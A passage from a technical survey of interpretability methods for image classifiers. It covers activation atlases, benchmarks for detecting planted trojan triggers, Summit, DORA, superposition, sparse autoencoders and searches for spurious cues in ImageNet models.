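| Style | Redrew 1 in 3,000 images in another texture | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82% to 100% |
| Natural object | Relabelled about 1 in 1,500 photographs that already showed the object | Fork, apple, sandwich, doughnut | 31% to 43% |

The cases that use natural objects are closest to the faults discussed in connection with atlases, because a network that learns to label any photograph of a fork "cicada" has learned a false link between a real object and a class.

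The researchers tested nine methods that produce pictures of possible triggers. They made 100 pictures per trojan with each method and kept the ten that scored best on the method's own objective. Participants saw these ten and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. There were ten groups of 100 people: nine each saw the pictures from a different method, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine.

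On average, people identified the triggers no more than half the time with any single method. SNAFUE and two kinds of generator-based patch were among the best. Combining all the methods gave the highest average, but the difference was not statistically significant. No method worked for the style triggers.

Feature visualization with a Fourier representation, which *Simple Activation Atlas* uses for its icons, was among the weakest methods. But visualizing the target class's output neuron was among the best when a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position. The representation of the image made a large difference, so feature visualization itself can't explain the poor results. Pictures of ten neurons from the layer before the output helped less than pictures of the output neuron. The researchers suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across several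 neurons, and that many of the pictures showed things unrelated to the trigger.

They also tested how well 16 attribution methods highlighted the patch triggers in photographs that contained them. Only six methods did better on average than an edge detector, and only one did so consistently. The atlas's formula, which they applied to pixels instead of a hidden layer, was not among the six. These results are a reason for caution about attribution, although the atlas applies the formula to activations, where *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* found attribution more consistent.

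In a variation of the test, the researchers added the four patch triggers to SNAFUE's collection of natural images, so that it only had to pick them out. SNAFUE ranked the correct trigger among its ten best patches for only two of the four, even though these triggers worked on more than 90% of test images.

Casper and colleagues point out several limits of their benchmark. It has only 12 trojans, and the results may depend on the survey's design. People forced to choose may pick the right option for a poor reason, for instance because meaningless noise looks more like it than like the others. Trojans also create unusually strong links, which may make them easier to find than ordinary faults. Casper and colleagues don't regard failure on the benchmark as strong evidence that a method has no value. Their paper also introduced two of the nine methods it tested, and a third came from the earlier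 work on generated patches, so independent tests would be useful.

### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to beat the earlier best result, in which people identified the trigger 49% of the time. Yun's team set a new record with a modified generator-based method. Contestants also had to name four secret triggers, all natural objects: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. An entry that used SNAFUE identified only the spoon. Yun's team identified all four, as did Nicolson with TextCAVs, which measures how sensitive a network is to concepts given as words.

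Both fully successful entries used a second network without trojans. TextCAVs, for example, ranked concepts by how much more strongly they affected the altered network than they affected an ordinary ImageNet classifier. This is a good way to find a planted fault, but it would miss a link such as the one between noodles and woks if both networks had learned it from the same photographs. The style triggers remained difficult for every method.

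Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximizing a class's logit tended to hide the trojans behind the ordinary features of the class. A picture optimized for "cicada" will mostly show an insect, even if a fork also produces that label. They switched to a score based on cosine similarity, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A class activation atlas may have an advantage here because it gives different patterns separate icons.

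### What an atlas could have found

The researchers didn't include activation atlases in the benchmark or the competition. An atlas built from ordinary photographs could not have shown a trigger that appears in none of them, such as a particular green star, unless something in the photographs happened to activate the same detectors. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* makes this objection to all methods that depend on a dataset. Methods that synthesize images can in principle produce a trigger that no available photograph contains.

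The natural objects are different, because ordinary training photographs contain forks. The researchers relabelled about one photograph in 1,500, or some 800 of ImageNet's 1.2 million. An atlas sample of a million photographs would include about 670 of these. If a fork covers 5% of the positions, the sample would contain about 33 vectors from forks. On the full map, they could easily be lost among cells of food and tableware. On a class atlas for "cicada" that selects vectors by the size of their attribution, they might form a separate icon among the insects.

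Someone could test this by planting the fork trojan in InceptionV1, building the "cicada" atlas from unaltered photographs, and giving people the same eight options as in the benchmark.

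## Maps of separate features instead of averaged activations

Even if forks had their own icon on the "cicada" atlas, that icon would represent whole activation vectors, including whatever else the patches contained. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* lists this among the method's limits. Each activation vector in a layer combines a few hundred neurons, and an atlas shows these combinations without separating them into their parts.

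Suppose the layer has one direction for sand and another for water, and a patch of beach contains two units of each. The patch's icon shows a beach, but it doesn't show that the same sand direction is also active in patches of desert, or the same water direction in patches of harbour. If each unit of sand adds 0.4 to the "sandbar" logit and each unit of water adds 0.1, the atlas gives the patch's total attribution of 1.0 without showing that 0.8 comes from the sand. Someone who knew the parts could also estimate what the network would do with sand next to something that never appears beside it in the sample, such as a piano.

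A map can't show every combination of features. With 500 features, there are 124,750 possible pairs and over 20 million groups of three, while a 20 by 20 grid has 400 cells. An atlas shows only combinations that occur in photographs, so it doesn't help people think of new ones. For the baseball in the sea, the researchers got one element from the map and had to come up with the rest. Carter and colleagues vaguely suspected that matrix factorization, which rewrites a table of numbers as a product of simpler tables, could separate out the parts, but they didn't know how.

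### Summit and the neurons that a class uses

One alternative is to show the neurons themselves and draw the connections between them. *SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) did this for InceptionV1, using all 1.2 million training photographs instead of a sample of positions.

For each photograph, their program records the highest activation that each neuron reaches anywhere in the image. It divides these values by their sum and picks neurons, strongest first, until they make up 3% of the total. It then builds a table for each layer of how often each neuron was picked across the photographs of each class.

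The program also estimates which neurons feed which. A convolutional neuron $j$ adds up a separate contribution from every neuron $i$ in the layer below:

$$Y_j = \sum_i X_i * K^{(j)}_i$$

Here $X_i$ is the grid of activations of neuron $i$, $K^{(j)}_i$ holds the weights that neuron $j$ applies to it, and $*$ is convolution. The program takes the highest value in each contribution and records the five largest contributors. If neuron $i$ is among the five in 800 photographs of a class, the line from $i$ to $j$ gets a weight of 800. Personalized PageRank, an algorithm related to Google's method for ranking web pages, then scores each neuron by its own count and its links to other important neurons, and the program draws the best-scoring neurons of each layer. The graph is based only on these counts and doesn't use distances between neurons.

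Summit also has a UMAP map, but each dot is one of the 1,000 classes, positioned according to its row in the table of counts. The map for each layer starts from the positions in the previous layer, so a reader can follow a class from one layer to the next. An atlas doesn't allow this because it lays out each layer separately. In early layers, "horsecart" lies near machines such as harvesters and snowploughs. It moves towards bison and oxen in the middle layers, then back to the machines at the end.

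The graph for "tench", a fish, contains many detectors for fingers, hands and people. Detectors for fish and scales don't appear until layer mixed4d, and they respond to the fish's body, not its eyes, face or fins. A later neuron responds to hands holding a fish. Hohman and colleagues then looked at the training photographs and found that most of them show a person holding the fish. They compared the tench with the lionfish, which has venomous spines and which people don't normally hold. Its graph contains detectors for stripes and quills but none for people.

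This is a good way to find a suspicious cue, and the lines show which earlier detectors feed the one for hands holding a fish, which an atlas can't show. But the counts measure how often a neuron is strongly active, not whether it supports the class. Neurons for hands would appear in the graph for "tench" even if the final layer gave them no weight, because the photographs contain hands. Multiplying each neuron's average activation at mixed5b by its weight for "tench" would remove this ambiguity at the last step.

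Counting by activation also favours neurons that respond to almost everything. Hohman and colleagues found five of these, including one in mixed3a that responds to the frame of the image, and had to remove them and recompute all the graphs. Whitening deals with a similar problem in atlas icons.

### DORA and neurons that don't fit in

In Summit, a person still has to choose a class to inspect. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, look for suspicious neurons without choosing a class and without any photographs. The only input is the network. For each neuron in a layer, a program makes several feature visualizations and feeds them back into the network. Let $\mu^i_j$ be the average activation of neuron $j$ on the pictures made for neuron $i$. The list $r_i = (\mu^i_1, \dots, \mu^i_k)$ describes how the whole layer responds to neuron $i$'s favourite pictures, and the distance between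 two neurons is

$$d(i,j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\cos(r_i, r_j)}$$

As an invented example with two neurons, suppose the pictures for the first neuron give activations of 10 in the first and 2 in the second, and the pictures for the second neuron give 3 and 9. The cosine and the distance are both about 0.5. If neither neuron responded to the other's pictures, the distance would be about 0.71.

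UMAP turns these distances into a flat map, which the researchers call a representation atlas, where each dot is a neuron. They then run a standard outlier test, which compares how crowded each neuron's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. The test uses the original distances, so errors in the map don't affect it.

| Network | Neurons in the layer | Neurons flagged | Notable neurons among them |
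|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | About 1% | One that detects Chinese characters |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 13 | Four whose pictures resemble Chinese characters |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,024 | 10 | One that detects Chinese characters |
| CLIP (ResNet-50 version) | 2,048 | 6 | One that responds to white backgrounds |

ImageNet has no class for watermarks, so a detector for Chinese characters is a strong sign that a network has learned something from how people collected the photographs. To check the neuron in ResNet-18, the researchers put random Chinese characters on ordinary photographs. The neuron's activation was higher for a marked photograph than for an unmarked one in 94% of pairs. Its neighbours on the map were also sensitive to the characters.

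In DenseNet-121, the researchers also found a neuron that detects Latin text, but only after flagging 3.5% of the neurons instead of 1%. They then retrained the network on chest X-rays, adjusting all of its weights, and the neuron still detected text almost as well as before (81% of pairs, down from 84%). A fault in a general classifier can therefore carry over to a medical one.

Unusual neurons aren't necessarily bad ones. In CLIP, the other five flagged neurons seemed to detect rare but natural things. For the faults that the atlas revealed, the more important problem is that bad neurons can look ordinary. A neuron for noodles would sit among the other neurons for food, and its position wouldn't suggest that it wrongly supports "wok". Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss unwanted behaviour if it is widespread, because it is then not unusual.

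They tested the method on a network trained on 200 classes of small photographs and ten classes of handwritten digits. The task was to pick out the ten digit outputs as outliers, where a score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The distance above averaged 0.76 over five outlier tests and scored 0.87 with the test they had used on ResNet-18. A simple correlation between activations on real photographs averaged 0.80. Synthetic pictures are therefore not clearly better than photographs for this purpose, but they can reveal things missing from the available photographs. For example, the closest ImageNet images don't explain a CLIP neuron for *Star Wars*.

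A neuron with two meanings is difficult for DORA because averaging over the neuron's pictures mixes the meanings, as averaging over a grid cell does in an activation atlas.

### What excites and inhibits one feature

*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) uses most of the activation atlas method but applies it to a single neuron or direction, which the paper calls a feature. Each point on its feature attribution atlas is an image. For each image, the method estimates how much every neuron in an earlier layer contributed to the feature by multiplying activation by gradient. An ordinary atlas does the same for a class but adds the products together, while this one keeps them separate. The sum of the products is roughly the feature's value. For an image of a blank wall, the positive and negative products might both total 0, while for another image they might total 5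 and −5. The feature's value is about 0 in both cases, but in the second, the negative contributions suppress a response that the positive ones would otherwise produce.

The program starts with 100,000 training photographs and keeps the 10,000 with the longest lists of contributions. UMAP places photographs with similar lists near each other, so two images are close if they excite and inhibit the feature for similar reasons. As in the original method, the program then divides the map into a grid, averages within each cell and optimizes an icon for each average. It also runs each icon through the network and colours its border by the activation it produces, a useful check that *Simple Activation Atlas* lacks.

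One of the mapped features, in mixed3b, appears to be inhibited by smooth patterns without fine detail. The informative region of its atlas is where excitation and inhibition meet. The paper concludes that the negative weights exist to keep the response moderate when an image contains both excitatory and inhibitory patterns, since the network would turn a large negative value on a smooth image into zero anyway.

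The paper also tests the attribution formula. For 20 random classes and several networks, the sum of all attributions in a layer followed the logit almost perfectly, except at the pixels or in very early layers. This gives some support to the labels of an ordinary atlas, but the formula could still divide a correct total wrongly among the patches.

### Superposition

All three projects show how neurons or their contributions combine, but a neuron doesn't always represent a single feature. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

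Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features: sand at (1, 0), water at (0, 1) and fur at (0.7, 0.7). Fur activates the first neuron, so that neuron alone can't distinguish fur from a weaker patch of sand. A neuron in the next layer can distinguish them by subtracting the second activation from the first. The result is 1 for sand, 0 for fur and −1 for water, and the neuron sets negative results to zero. Two neurons can represent three features this way as long as the features rarely occur in the same patch, because a patch with both sand and water gives (1, 1), which has the same direction as fur.

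Averaging can therefore mislead more than it did in the example of fur and brickwork. If a grid cell contains some patches of sand and some of water, their average also points in the direction of fur. The icon could then show a clear picture of fur instead of an odd mixture, even though none of the patches contained fur.

*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* shows the effect in small networks that compute the absolute values of six numbers, most of which are zero at any given time. With 12 hidden neurons, two for each number, every output depended only on its own input. With 10, 8 or 6, inputs also excited and inhibited other numbers' outputs, and the inhibition kept the excitation from producing a false response.

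The paper compared 20 random neurons in each layer of InceptionV1. The neurons shared almost none of the photographs that activated them most, but in later layers, many of them increasingly shared the photographs with the largest positive and negative contributions. Superposition would produce this pattern, but crowded photographs that excite many detectors at once might also do so. Either way, an attribution atlas for a feature in a late layer may contain many images that have little to do with that feature.

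### Sparse autoencoders trained on InceptionV1

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features from the overlapping ones. It rewrites each activation vector $h$ as a constant vector $b$ plus a few directions $d_i$ from a dictionary that is usually much larger than the number of neurons:

$$h \approx \hat h = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i$$

Each $f_i(h)$ is zero or positive and tells how strongly feature $i$ is present. In the basic version, training adjusts the directions, and the weights that compute $f_i$, to reduce

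$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(h)$$

where every $d_i$ has a length of 1. The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second penalizes the use of many features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

In the example, the vector (0.7, 0.7) could be 0.7 of sand plus 0.7 of water, with a penalty of 1.4, or one unit of fur, with a penalty of about 1. The autoencoder uses fur because its penalty is lower, which is right if the patch shows an animal. For the beach patch at (1, 1), the penalty is about 1.4 for fur and 2 for sand plus water, so the autoencoder wrongly uses fur again. Such exact coincidences should be rare with hundreds of neurons, but the penalty still favors fewer features. If sand and water often appear together, the autoencoder can also reduce the penalty by learning a single direction for beaches, which would recombine the features it was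 supposed to separate.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's five earliest layers, up to mixed3b. The autoencoders separated the activations of an early-layer neuron that researchers had been unable to classify into features for brightness gradients in different directions, colour contrast and complex edge-like patterns. They also split a mixed3b neuron that responds to boundaries, and more strongly when one side is fur, into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur. These are selected examples, and Gorton calls the work a very early report that doesn't try to show systematically how common such results are.

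*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) continued with layers mixed4a to mixed4e. Instead of using a penalty term, its autoencoders keep the 32 strongest features for each activation vector and set the rest to zero. The dictionary has 16 times as many features as the layer has neurons, or 8,192 for mixed4c. Many animal features depend heavily on neurons with a 5 by 5 window, while colour features in mixed4d tend to depend on neurons with a 1 by 1 window.

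Bozoukov also drew UMAP maps of the learned features associated with the 5 by 5 neurons of mixed4b and mixed4c, with each dot representing the direction $d_i$ of one feature. On both maps, the features for animals seem to form a ring around the others. Bozoukov takes this similarity as a sign that the two layers are related. This is weak evidence, because UMAP can create shapes that aren't in the data, and Bozoukov compared the rings by eye. A map of random directions drawn with the same settings would show whether rings appear anyway.

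Bozoukov also links features across layers by removing the activation vector most closely related to a feature and finding which vector in the next layer changes most. This evidence doesn't depend on UMAP, and it shows chains of features that an atlas can't. In one chain, features for animals facing left and animals facing right in mixed4b lead to a feature for animals' faces in mixed4c, which leads to features for white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d.

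The way both projects collected activations could make spurious correlations harder to find. Most positions in a photograph show background and produce weak activations. To save computation, Gorton sampled strong activations more often, and Bozoukov used only the ten strongest positions in each photograph. But backgrounds, such as the sea for "snorkel" and the snow for "red fox", were among the most useful things on the atlases. A dictionary trained on few weak activations may represent these cues poorly.

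### One detector for baseballs and sharks, or two?

Superposition suggests two possible explanations for the detector that baseballs and sharks seem to share. The layer may have one feature for a pattern found on both objects, perhaps a jagged one of red and white. Or it may have two features, one for baseballs and one for sharks' mouths, whose directions overlap.

The pasted baseball can't tell them apart. At mixed5b, where the logits are linear, a feature $i$ with strength $f_i$ at one position adds

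$$\frac{f_i}{49}\,(w_c\cdot d_i)$$

to the logit of class $c$, where $w_c$ is the list of the class's weights. If there is one shared feature, it simply has a positive product with the weights for both classes. If there are two, suppose the weights for "great white shark" point along the shark direction, and the baseball direction has a cosine of 0.3 with it. A baseball then adds 30% as much to the shark logit as an equally strong shark's mouth would. A pasted baseball could change the label in either case.

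The visual resemblance favours a single feature, since two overlapping directions don't need to have anything in common. But this is only mild evidence, because people easily find a resemblance once they know a network has confused two things.

The closest parallel is a neuron in mixed3b that responds to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton's autoencoder split it into a feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. The third feature's maximum activation fell, while those of the other two rose. This suggests that the neuron combines two features, although the third didn't disappear.

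The method can also be applied to mixed5b. According to Bozoukov, Gorton has obtained interpretable features from neurons in that layer that respond to unrelated things. An experimenter could therefore run patches of baseballs and sharks' mouths through an autoencoder for mixed5b and see whether they activate the same feature.

If they activated the same feature, and the result held for different penalties and dictionary sizes, a single visual feature would be the better explanation. If they activated different features, the answer would be less clear, because a large dictionary can divide one real feature into narrower versions, as may have happened with the general boundary and the boundary with fur.

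Artificial images would give a better test. Gorton used drawings of curves with systematically varied orientations and radii to measure what each curve feature responds to. Someone could similarly draw a series of red and white patterns that change gradually from stitching to teeth, without a ball or a shark around them. A response that stayed high throughout the series would suggest one feature, while a drop in the middle would suggest two.

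### Gradual changes in a list of separate features

A map of sparse features may not capture continuous variation, such as changes in orientation, as well as an atlas does, because a feature dictionary is a list of separate items. Some of the most striking patterns on the atlas were gradual, such as changes in the number of fruit or the shift from a single person to a crowd.

Gorton's curve detectors show how an autoencoder can represent a continuous quantity such as orientation. Each known neuron responds to curves around one orientation, and some orientations in between are not covered. The autoencoder found features that match these neurons and others that fill several of the gaps. It therefore covers the range of orientations with overlapping detectors, not with one feature whose strength gives the angle. This may describe the layer accurately, since the neurons work in the same way.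 But someone looking at the features one by one could easily miss that they belong together, and the number of features would be a poor measure of how many different things the layer represents.

A map could make the family of curve features visible again. Features for neighbouring orientations should have similar directions $d_i$, so the family should form a ring when a program arranges the features by similarity. The rings on Bozoukov's maps instead consist of assorted animal features, and no known quantity changes along them.

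The wide digit network of Gilboa and Gur-Ari would be a good place to test whether a map of features can preserve a gradual change. Its activations for each digit form a ring ordered by how far the researchers shifted the image, so the correct order is known. An experimenter could train autoencoders with dictionaries of several sizes on these activations, then check whether each feature responds to one range of shifts and whether the angles between the features' directions are enough to put those ranges back in order. If the order is lost, the original atlas would still be the better tool for seeing the gradual change.

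## Measuring reliance on spurious cues across many classes

Carter and colleagues studied one pair of classes at a time and expected that a systematic search for faults would need a different approach. ImageNet has too many pairs for anyone to read a map of each. Other methods use a program to pick out a few candidate cues for every class, so a person has much less to look at. These methods differ in how they choose the candidates and how well they check that the classifier relies on them.

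### Grouping heatmaps

A heatmap colours each pixel of a photograph by how much it contributed to the classifier's answer. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used a program to sort large numbers of heatmaps. The program computes a heatmap for each photograph of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups those with similar patterns. A person then looks at a few examples from each group.

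For the class "horse", one group had its strongest colours in a corner of the picture instead of on the animal. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a photographer's tag there. The classifier no longer labelled the picture "horse" after the researchers removed the tag, and it labelled a photograph of a car "horse" after they pasted the tag into it.

The tag was easy to find because it was always in the same place. The program compares heatmaps by position, so it would split a cue whose position varies from picture to picture, such as a bird feeder, across many groups.

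### Asking people what belongs to the object

Singla and Feizi, who made *Salient ImageNet*, looked at neurons in the layer just before the logits. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, because the neurons of such networks often respond to things people can recognise. For a class $c$, they ranked each neuron $k$ by

$$I_{c,k} = w_{c,k}\,\bar r_{c,k}$$

where $\bar r_{c,k}$ is the neuron's average activation over the training photographs that the network assigns to the class, and $w_{c,k}$ is the neuron's weight for that class. This is one neuron's share of the attribution that an atlas uses at the last layer, averaged over photographs.

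Crowd workers then judged the five highest-ranked neurons of each class. For each neuron, five workers saw the five photographs that excited it most, heatmaps of its response, and versions of the photographs that a program had altered to excite it further. Each worker decided whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them chose a separate object or the background, the researchers counted the neuron as spurious for that class.

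The original study covered 232 classes, with five neurons for each. Of the 1,160 neurons, 160 were spurious, and they affected 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five were spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious cases among 5,000, spread over 357 classes. Each case needed five judgements, or about 25,000 in total.

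To test whether other classifiers use the same cues, Singla and Feizi added noise to the relevant part of the photograph:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z\odot m)$$

Here $z$ is random noise, $\sigma$ sets its strength, and the mask $m$ comes from the heatmap, so the noise is strongest where the neuron responds most. They added this noise to the class's 65 training photographs that activated the neuron most. In "drake" photographs, noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 by at least 41 percentage points, while noise on the bird lowered it by less than 5. Across all classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on the object.

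Backgrounds are usually larger than a bird's head, so they receive more noise in total. The researchers therefore repeated some comparisons with stronger noise on the object, to make the totals similar. With this stronger noise, accuracy for "drake" fell by at most 17 points, still far less than with noise on the water. But the result reversed for "house finch", "coucal" and "jacamar". For "house finch", noise on the bird lowered accuracy by 60 points, while a similar amount on the spurious region lowered it by 25. The paper reports similar trends with matched noise, but these three classes show that part of the apparent reliance on backgrounds comes from their size.

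### Photographs that contain only the cue

Neuhaus and colleagues used a stricter test, looking for cues that make a network predict a class even when the object is missing from the picture. They also used combinations of neurons instead of single neurons.

For each training photograph of a class, their program multiplies every activation in the layer before the logits by its weight for the class. It then applies principal component analysis to the results. Each component is a combination that varies a lot among the photographs of the class, often because it is strong in only some of them. The logit of class $c$ is the sum of the contributions $\alpha_l$ of all the components, plus a constant:

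$$z_c(x) = \text{constant}_c + \sum_l \alpha_l(x)$$

The program makes a feature visualization for each of the 128 components that vary most, starting from a plain grey image and allowing only limited changes. It keeps the ten whose pictures the network most confidently assigns to the class. If a picture made for "hummingbird" shows a feeder and no bird, and the network still classifies it as "hummingbird", the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that label. This step requires a network that resists adversarial examples, since the pictures would otherwise be meaningless noise.

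A researcher looked at the ten pictures for each class, along with heatmaps and the photographs in which each component was strongest. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components in 233 classes remained.

The total is lower than the 630 cases from the crowd study because the criteria were stricter, but the search also found cues that the crowd study had missed. Of the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues selected for further tests, 46 had no spurious feature in the crowd-labelled data. One reason the crowd study missed cues is that the most important neurons of a class often respond to the same thing. For "badger", the same five photographs most strongly activated three of the five neurons, so workers learned little from the second and third. For "groom", workers labelled three neurons as spurious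 and a fourth as part of the object, although all four responded to nearly the same thing.

For each of the 100 selected cues, the researchers searched nine million photographs for pictures that showed the cue without the object. They kept 75 for each cue, and two people confirmed that the object was absent. The classifiers labelled graffiti as "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves as "koala".

The researchers score a network by how well it separates these pictures from real photographs of the class. The score is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen real photograph a higher probability for the class than a randomly chosen picture of the cue. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The network used for the search averaged 0.630. The best network trained only on the usual 1,000 classes averaged 0.882. Several networks first trained on larger collections exceeded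 0.9, including one based on CLIP that scored 0.912.

A network can score high on a class and still mislabel most pictures that show only the spurious cue. One network scored 0.93 for "quill" but gave that label to more than 70% of the pictures that showed only handwriting. It was only slightly less confident about them than about real quills. It did even worse on "puck", scoring 0.69 and giving that label to every picture that showed only the cue. Pucks are tiny or invisible in many training photographs, and the researchers concluded that the network had learned to recognize the ice hockey players and the rink instead.

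The pictures also give too high an estimate of how often such a cue causes a mistake, because the researchers kept only those that had already fooled at least two of four networks. A small check avoided this problem. The researchers collected ten pictures for each of three cues without consulting any network, then changed the logit to

$$z_c^{\text{new}}(x) = z_c(x) - \sum_{l\in S_c}\max\big(0,\alpha_l(x)\big)$$

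where $S_c$ is the set of spurious components for the class. This removes whatever support they give and leaves the rest of the logit alone. The number of mistakes fell from six to three for bird feeders, from eight to four for the houses and canals associated with "gondola", and from seven to none for flags without a flagpole. Thirty pictures are few, but they show that the components did contribute to the mistakes. On ordinary test photographs, the change lowered the network's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

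### Reading concept circuits from a vision transformer

These searches still rely on a person to decide whether each candidate is spurious. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tried to automate that decision for vision transformers, a newer kind of network. A vision transformer cuts a photograph into patches, 196 in a common version, and keeps an activation vector for each. An extra vector collects information about the whole picture. Each layer updates the vectors first with attention, which moves information between them, and then with a small network called an MLP, which processes each one separately.

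The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLPs. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses a few features from a large dictionary at a time, but it predicts what the MLPs add to the vectors instead of rewriting the vectors themselves. If $x^l$ is the input to the MLP in layer $l$, the transcoder computes

$$z^l = \phi\big(W^l_{\text{enc}}x^l\big), \qquad \hat y^l = \sum_{l'\le l} W^{l'\to l}_{\text{dec}}\,z^{l'}$$

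The list $z^l$ contains the strengths of the layer's features, and $\phi$ sets small ones to zero. The prediction $\hat y^l$ of the MLP's output can use features from the same layer and all earlier ones. Training used 250 million vectors from ImageNet's training photographs. Larger dictionaries reproduced the MLPs more accurately, but their features were harder to interpret. The researchers chose a dictionary of 6,144 features.

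Each feature becomes a node in a graph that the researchers call a concept circuit. A person identifies what a node represents by looking at the photographs that activate it most.

The edges come from the transcoder's weights. A feature $s$ has a decoder vector for each later layer it affects, which gives what it adds there. A later feature $t$ has an encoder vector, which gives the direction it responds to. The raw weight of the edge is the dot product of the two, with the decoder vectors added up over the layers $L_{st}$ in between:

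$$w_{s\to t} = \Big(\sum_{l\in L_{st}} W^{s,l}_{\text{dec}}\Big)\cdot W^{t}_{\text{enc}}$$

In an invented two-dimensional example, a feature for wheels adds (0.5, 0.2) in one layer and (0.3, 0) in the next, and a feature for buses has the encoder vector (1, 0.5). The wheel feature's two vectors sum to (0.8, 0.2), so the raw weight is 0.9.

Two features can have a large raw weight even if they are hardly ever active together, because thousands of features share the same limited space. The researchers call this interference. To reduce it, they multiply the raw weight by the share of the data in which both features are active:

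$$\hat w_{s\to t} = P(a_s>0 \text{ and } a_t>0)\;w_{s\to t}$$

If wheels and buses are active together in 10% of the data, the edge gets a weight of 0.09. A pair with a raw weight of 2 that is active together in only 1% of the data gets 0.02. Chen and colleagues describe the graph as independent of any particular input, which is true in that it doesn't change from photograph to photograph. But the edges depend on the data as well as the model's weights, so a different collection of photographs would give different edges.

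To check whether the edges reflect what the model does, the researchers used 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For each, they took the ten earlier features with the largest edge weights and replaced their activations with averages. The three models were CLIP, DINO, which learned from images without labels, and a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs:

| Features replaced with averages | CLIP | DINO | Trained on labels |
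|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| Ten at random | 66% | 73% | 66% |
| Ten with the largest raw weights | 48% | 67% | 60% |
| Ten most often active together with the target | 50% | 72% | 62% |
| Ten with the largest combined weights | 22% | 62% | 44% |

The random features are a weak control because many of them are probably inactive in photographs of the class. The features chosen by how often they are active are a better control, and replacing them lowered accuracy much less than replacing the features with the largest combined weights. The edges therefore carry information about which features matter. The effect was much smaller for DINO than for CLIP.

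### Graffiti, bird feeders and rare features

To find spurious cues for a class, the method starts with the feature that most influences the class's logit. For every earlier feature, it considers the edge weight to this target, which represents how much the model relies on the earlier feature, and how often both features are active in the same photograph. It measures this co-occurrence on photographs of the class from ImageNet, LVIS and Visual Genome. Using several datasets helps because a cue that is common in ImageNet only by accident should be less common elsewhere.

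The researchers classify a high-weight feature as causal if it often accompanies the target and as spurious if it rarely does. If a feature often accompanies the target but has a low weight, the model apparently ignores it, perhaps because many classes share it.

In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, this rule flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues had found both cues in other networks. This agreement is encouraging, but it is the only evidence Chen and colleagues offer for the two flags. They didn't replace the graffiti feature with its average and check whether the model became less likely to answer "freight car", although they had used that test for the edges. They also don't report how many flags across ImageNet would be false.

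Interference could produce false flags. The paper uses "global weight" for both the raw weight and the combined one, and doesn't specify which the rule uses. If the rule uses raw weights, it flags large weights between features that are seldom active together, which is how the researchers describe interference. If it uses combined weights, a feature that is seldom active with the target is unlikely to get a high weight.

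The rule also treats rarity as a sign that a feature is spurious, but a rare feature can be part of the object. Some male hummingbirds, for example, have a bright throat that shows only from certain angles, so a feature for it might have a high weight but appear in few photographs. Conversely, nearly every photograph of a fireboat contains water, so the rule would count water as causal if the model relied on it, even though water isn't part of the boat.

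The transcoder approximates the MLPs and, as the researchers acknowledge, captures attention only indirectly. This is another weakness that may matter for backgrounds, because a feeder and a bird usually occupy different patches, and attention is the step that carries information between patches.

### Birds on the wrong background

Chen and colleagues intervened on a cue they already knew about, the background in the Waterbirds dataset. Most of its training photographs show waterbirds in front of water and landbirds in front of land. The researchers trained a simple classifier on top of CLIP's last layer. In front of land, it recognised 98% of landbirds but only 48% of waterbirds.

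This test used circuits built from individual photographs, with edges based on activation times gradient, the formula that atlases use for attribution. Features that appeared in circuits from both water and land training photographs presumably help to identify the bird, while features that appeared in only one of the two presumably represent the background. Replacing the background features with averages raised accuracy on waterbirds in front of land to 71%, but lowered accuracy on landbirds in front of land to 95%. An existing method in which people choose the concepts to remove reached 60% on these waterbirds. The same procedure with a sparse autoencoder reached 53%.

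Both groups in this comparison have land backgrounds, so an intervention that only made the classifier answer "waterbird" more often would also raise accuracy on waterbirds and lower it on landbirds. This explanation is plausible because replacing the same number of randomly chosen active features had the opposite effect, giving 100% accuracy on landbirds and 22% on waterbirds. Accuracy on landbirds in front of water would distinguish the two explanations. It should rise if the classifier relies less on the background and fall if it only favours "waterbird" more.

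### Hands and held objects

Object detectors, which both locate and name things in a picture, can have similar faults. Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025), in *BlueGlass*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects described in words. They then looked at the 64 detections that activated each feature most strongly in a set of everyday photographs.

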